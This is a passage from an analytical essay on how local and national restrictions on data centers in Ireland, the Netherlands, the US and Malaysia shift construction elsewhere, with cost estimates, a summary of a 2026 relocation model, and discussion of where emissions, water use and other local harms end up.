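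Some companies that couldn't connect to the grid near Dublin stayed in Ireland. The developer Echelon, for example, launched two projects in County Wicklow worth an estimated €3.5 billion, according to the Irish Examiner's *Data centres will shift away from Ireland without grid planning, says think-tank*. Others looked abroad. The Journal (2024) reported growing investment in Spain, where governments were offering tax exemptions and faster permits, while planners in South Dublin had refused Google's expansion for lack of grid capacity. Bloomberg's *Ireland Is Trying to Get Back on the Data Center Bandwagon* (2026) describes Irish electricians and welders also flying out to build data centers across Europe.

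The size of the shift is uncertain. The Irish Times' *Data centre restrictions driving investment to other countries, says industry group* (2024) reports that an industry group blamed the limits for lost investment and pointed to more than €7 billion of Microsoft projects elsewhere in Europe. The group wanted looser rules, and Microsoft might have built those projects anyway. Amazon might also have gone ahead anyway with its €33.7 billion plan for Spain, which Whelan cites as a warning to Ireland in *High electricity costs threaten Irelands data centre and AI expansion*. Dublin still had 1,150 MW in operation in the first half of 2025, just behind London's 1,189 MW, according to KPMG's *Ireland's data centre policy reset*.

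In December 2025, the regulator replaced the near-moratorium with conditions. DLA Piper's *New Irish Large Energy Users Connection Policy* (2026) explains that a data center requesting more than about 10 MW must provide new generation on site or nearby that can run on demand. It must also arrange new renewable generation equal to at least 80% of its yearly electricity use. A campus drawing 200 MW around the clock would need roughly 530 MW of wind turbines to meet the renewable requirement, if the turbines averaged 30% of their maximum output. Meeting these conditions is expensive, but they give developers a way to build, which the earlier policy often didn't.

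### The Netherlands

Amsterdam and neighboring Haarlemmermeer stopped approving new data centers in July 2019. They lifted the pause a year later but limited where and how much companies could build. In February 2022, the national government paused permits for the largest data centers, except in two northern municipalities that already had some. Meta dropped plans for a huge campus at Zeewolde the same year after political opposition.

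The Dutch rules are a weaker test of whether blocked construction moves elsewhere, because they steered builders toward chosen places instead of closing the whole country to them. KPMG's figures imply that Amsterdam had less than 1,150 MW of data-center capacity in early 2025, since Dublin was ahead of it. But Amsterdam's crowded electricity grid would have slowed construction even without a moratorium.

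### What American builders can do, and what it costs

A developer's cheapest response is to move to another county or state before spending much. The hypothetical developer of a 200 MW campus loses only about $2 million if the county board refuses the project at the first hearing. The delay may be a bigger problem than the lost money, because the new site needs its own grid study and approvals. Moving might add months if the new utility has spare power, or years if it has to build new lines.

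A developer can avoid the wait for the grid by **generating its own power**. Qu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Moving bits instead of watts*, model data-center costs around the world. Excluding computers, self-powered data centers in regions with crowded grids cost an average of $17.70 per watt of IT load, compared with $9.60 if they move to better locations. For the hypothetical campus, with 167 MW of computers, the difference is about $1.35 billion, part of which is due to expensive land rather than generators.

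If every campus had to pay an extra $1.35 billion, the illustrative company would want about 12% fewer of them. But at current on-demand prices for computing, that is about two months of a campus's earnings, so paying it can make sense if the alternative is waiting years for a grid connection. Self-powered projects also need gas turbines, which are scarce, and air permits, which Texas froze for about eight weeks in the autumn.

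**A smaller site** can avoid some restrictions. New York's pause applies to data centers of 50 MW or more, so a developer could still build a 49 MW one with about 41 MW of computers. Matching the original campus would take four such sites, each with its own land, approvals and grid connection. The stricter bill awaiting Governor Hochul's decision would remove this option.

**Redesigning the cooling system** is usually much cheaper than moving. In Chile, a court partly annulled the approval of Google's Cerrillos data center in February 2024 because the environmental review hadn't considered how climate change would affect the local aquifer. Google withdrew the design and said it would propose one with air cooling, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Qu and colleagues put cooling and other mechanical systems at 22% to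 33% of construction costs. A redesign that made those systems 20% more expensive would add $100 million to $145 million to the cost of the hypothetical campus, less than 2% of the total. The delay from repeating the environmental review could cost more than that.

Developers are also paying communities directly. Barkin and colleagues expect it to become standard for American candidates to demand that data centers pay for their own infrastructure. They also cite AirTrunk's offer in Australia of A$37 million in credits on household electricity bills, which is 1% of the campus's A$3.7 billion cost. At that rate, the developer of the hypothetical campus would pay $82 million.

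Amazon and Google have started dropping secrecy agreements with local governments. This costs almost nothing directly, but landowners may ask for a higher price if they know the buyer is a trillion-dollar company, and opponents get more time to organize. For a company that plans to build many campuses, the trust it gains may be worth a slower first hearing.

These measures do little for people who object to the building itself. Jim and Azhar report that the land developer near one site in Johor set up two free car washes after residents complained about dust, but another resident had bought a house for its view of hills that builders have since leveled.

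### How far could computing move?

Qu and colleagues' study, published in October 2026, asks what would happen if companies put new data centers where power is plentiful and served distant customers over fiber-optic cables. It covers 149 countries, estimates construction costs in more than 4,000 regions and includes over 240,000 high-voltage power lines. For 2030, the model chooses locations that minimize:

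Total yearly cost + penalty × capacity still waiting for a connection

The yearly cost includes electricity, maintenance and construction. The construction cost is spread over the data center's life at an interest rate that depends on the country. For a local investor, the model uses that country's average cost of capital. For a multinational, it uses a worldwide rate for AI investment plus a premium for the country's risk. The model excludes places where capital would cost more than the project is likely to earn.

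If companies relied only on expanding local energy supplies, 10% to 15% of the world's data-center capacity would still face connection delays in 2030. Moving the delayed capacity elsewhere could bring more than 95% of it online. In a scenario with slow growth in AI demand, 45% of all relocated capacity comes from the United States, and 47% of all relocated capacity goes to Canada. With faster growth, Canada's share falls to 29% as its best sites fill up, and more of Europe's relocated capacity goes to the Middle East.

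Distance turns out to be a fairly loose limit. Qu and colleagues allow a response time of 100 milliseconds for most services, including 5 milliseconds of processing. A round trip through fiber takes 0.01 milliseconds per kilometer, and cables are about 20% longer than the direct route:

Maximum distance = (100 − 5) / (0.01 × 1.2) ≈ 7,900 km

A data center in Norway could therefore serve customers in Washington, DC. If the limit were 50 milliseconds, the maximum distance would be 3,750 km. Qu and colleagues find that this would raise the share of delayed capacity left over by only about 3%. They assume that 5% of computing, such as controlling robots, has to stay close to its users.

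The interest rate has a large effect on the yearly cost of a building. If investors want 8% a year in one country and 12% in another, a building that lasts 20 years costs 10.2 cents a year per dollar of construction in the first country and 13.4 cents in the second. The building would have to be 24% cheaper to build in the second country to have the same yearly cost.

The study's construction costs also leave out servers and chips, which make up most of a data center's cost. Investors would probably want the same risk premium on that equipment. For the hypothetical campus, moving could save about $200 million a year in building costs and perhaps another $20 million in electricity. A risk premium of about 3 percentage points on the whole campus, chips included, would cancel those savings. The premium should be well below that in Canada and the Nordic countries, which investors consider safe,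 but in some of the cheaper destinations it might be high enough to cancel the savings.

The study is good evidence that geography and cables would allow much of the blocked construction to move elsewhere, but it is much weaker as a forecast that it will. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that they don't account for energy security or data security, and that the full benefit depends on removing national barriers to data and construction. Their model also doesn't include opposition from local councils.

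### Why a project may have nowhere to go

Places that take construction blocked elsewhere can fill up quickly. AMRO reports that by December 2024 companies had applied for more than 11,000 MW of power for Malaysian data centers, about 40% of Peninsular Malaysia's generating capacity. In Johor, only 0.7% of data-center space for rent was vacant in the first half of 2026, so a company that can't build in Singapore usually has to wait for a new building in Johor. Estimates of how much new capacity is coming differ widely. Business Today gives 2,486 MW of planned capacity, while TechRepublic's *Malaysia Data Center Growth Surges as Johor Capacity Tightens* (2026) cites an incoming pipeline of 8,542 MW.

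Export rules narrow the choice further. The United States controls which countries and companies can receive its most advanced AI chips, so a campus abroad may need a license that a campus in Ohio wouldn't. These controls can also displace construction, since they give Chinese companies a reason to rent computing power in countries where the chips are available. Malaysia's tighter approvals in 2025 complicated China's access to AI chips, according to The Star's *Malaysia reins in data centre growth, complicating China's AI chip access* (2025).

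Restrictions also tend to follow the construction. Johor set up a committee to vet data centers in 2024 and rejected about 30% of applications between June and October that year. In late 2025, it banned the two most water-intensive types. By February 2026, Malaysia had been restricting new data centers unrelated to AI for almost two years, according to Bernama's *Non-AI Data Centres Restricted, Power and Water Supply Sufficient* (2026). That month, residents of southern Johor held the country's first protests against a data center. In November, Free Malaysia Today's *Only 21mil litres per day of treated water approved for data centres* (2026) reported that the state had approved less than a third of the 73 million liters of treated water a day that applicants originally requested.

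Developers have already begun looking farther away, and an analyst at the property firm Savills told Jim and Azhar that inquiries about Thailand were increasing. Each move adds delay, and the remaining locations may be worse. The same could happen in the United States, where hundreds of localities have adopted moratoriums. A developer refused by one county could turn to another just as it stops accepting applications. The 70% in the opening example is therefore more plausible for isolated refusals than for restrictions spreading across many states.

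### Do the harms move too?

Moving a data center can solve a local shortage. Starting in 2022, some housing developers in parts of West London learned that they might wait until 2037 for an electricity connection, partly because data centers had taken much of the grid's capacity. Building the next data center somewhere with spare power would help those developers without necessarily hurting anyone else.

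The effect on the climate depends on where the data centers go. Qu and colleagues estimate that relocation would cut yearly carbon dioxide emissions from new data centers by 38%, from 185 million to 115 million tons. Most of the reduction would come from moving American capacity to Canada's cleaner grid. But emissions in the Middle East and North Africa would rise by 29 million tons, and moving capacity from Europe to North Africa would increase emissions overall, so blocking a data center in France to protect the climate could raise emissions.

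Water use follows the same pattern. Moving a data center from a dry region to a wet one reduces the strain on water supplies, but generating power on site can increase it, because some power plants also need cooling water. Johor's data centers use only 1.05% of the state's treated water, according to EconoTimes' *Johor Says Data Centers Use 1.05% of Treated Water Output* (2026), and officials blame drought for falling reservoir levels. Some neighborhoods could still have shortages despite the low statewide share. A Malaysian government minister warned in October that data centers sometimes win approval without regard to the available supply, according to Alhadjri's *Johari warns states against overcommitting water for data centres* (2026).

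Data centers that leave the grid spare households some costs but put power plants near their neighbors. Those that stay on it can raise costs for everyone, as happened in Ireland. The government and grid operator arranged emergency gas generators at an estimated cost of €1 billion, and grid upgrades added roughly €100 to the average family's bills in 2024, according to AlgorithmWatch's *What Ireland’s Data Center Crisis Means for the EU’s AI Sovereignty Plans*. Ireland's new rules are meant to prevent a repeat by requiring data centers to supply power to the market when it runs short. If they use gas to do so, Dublin's grid will be more reliable, but local pollution will increase.

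When a blocked data center is built elsewhere, the noise, traffic and lost views affect other people instead. Those people may be fewer or may welcome the tax revenue, but they may also have less power to refuse. They are unlikely to gain many jobs, because AMRO estimates that most data centers employ only 30 to 50 permanent staff once they are running.

When most blocked construction moves elsewhere, opponents who want less AI rather than a quieter neighborhood achieve little of their goal. In the opening example, they stop 10 GW locally, but the world ends up with only 2 GW less.
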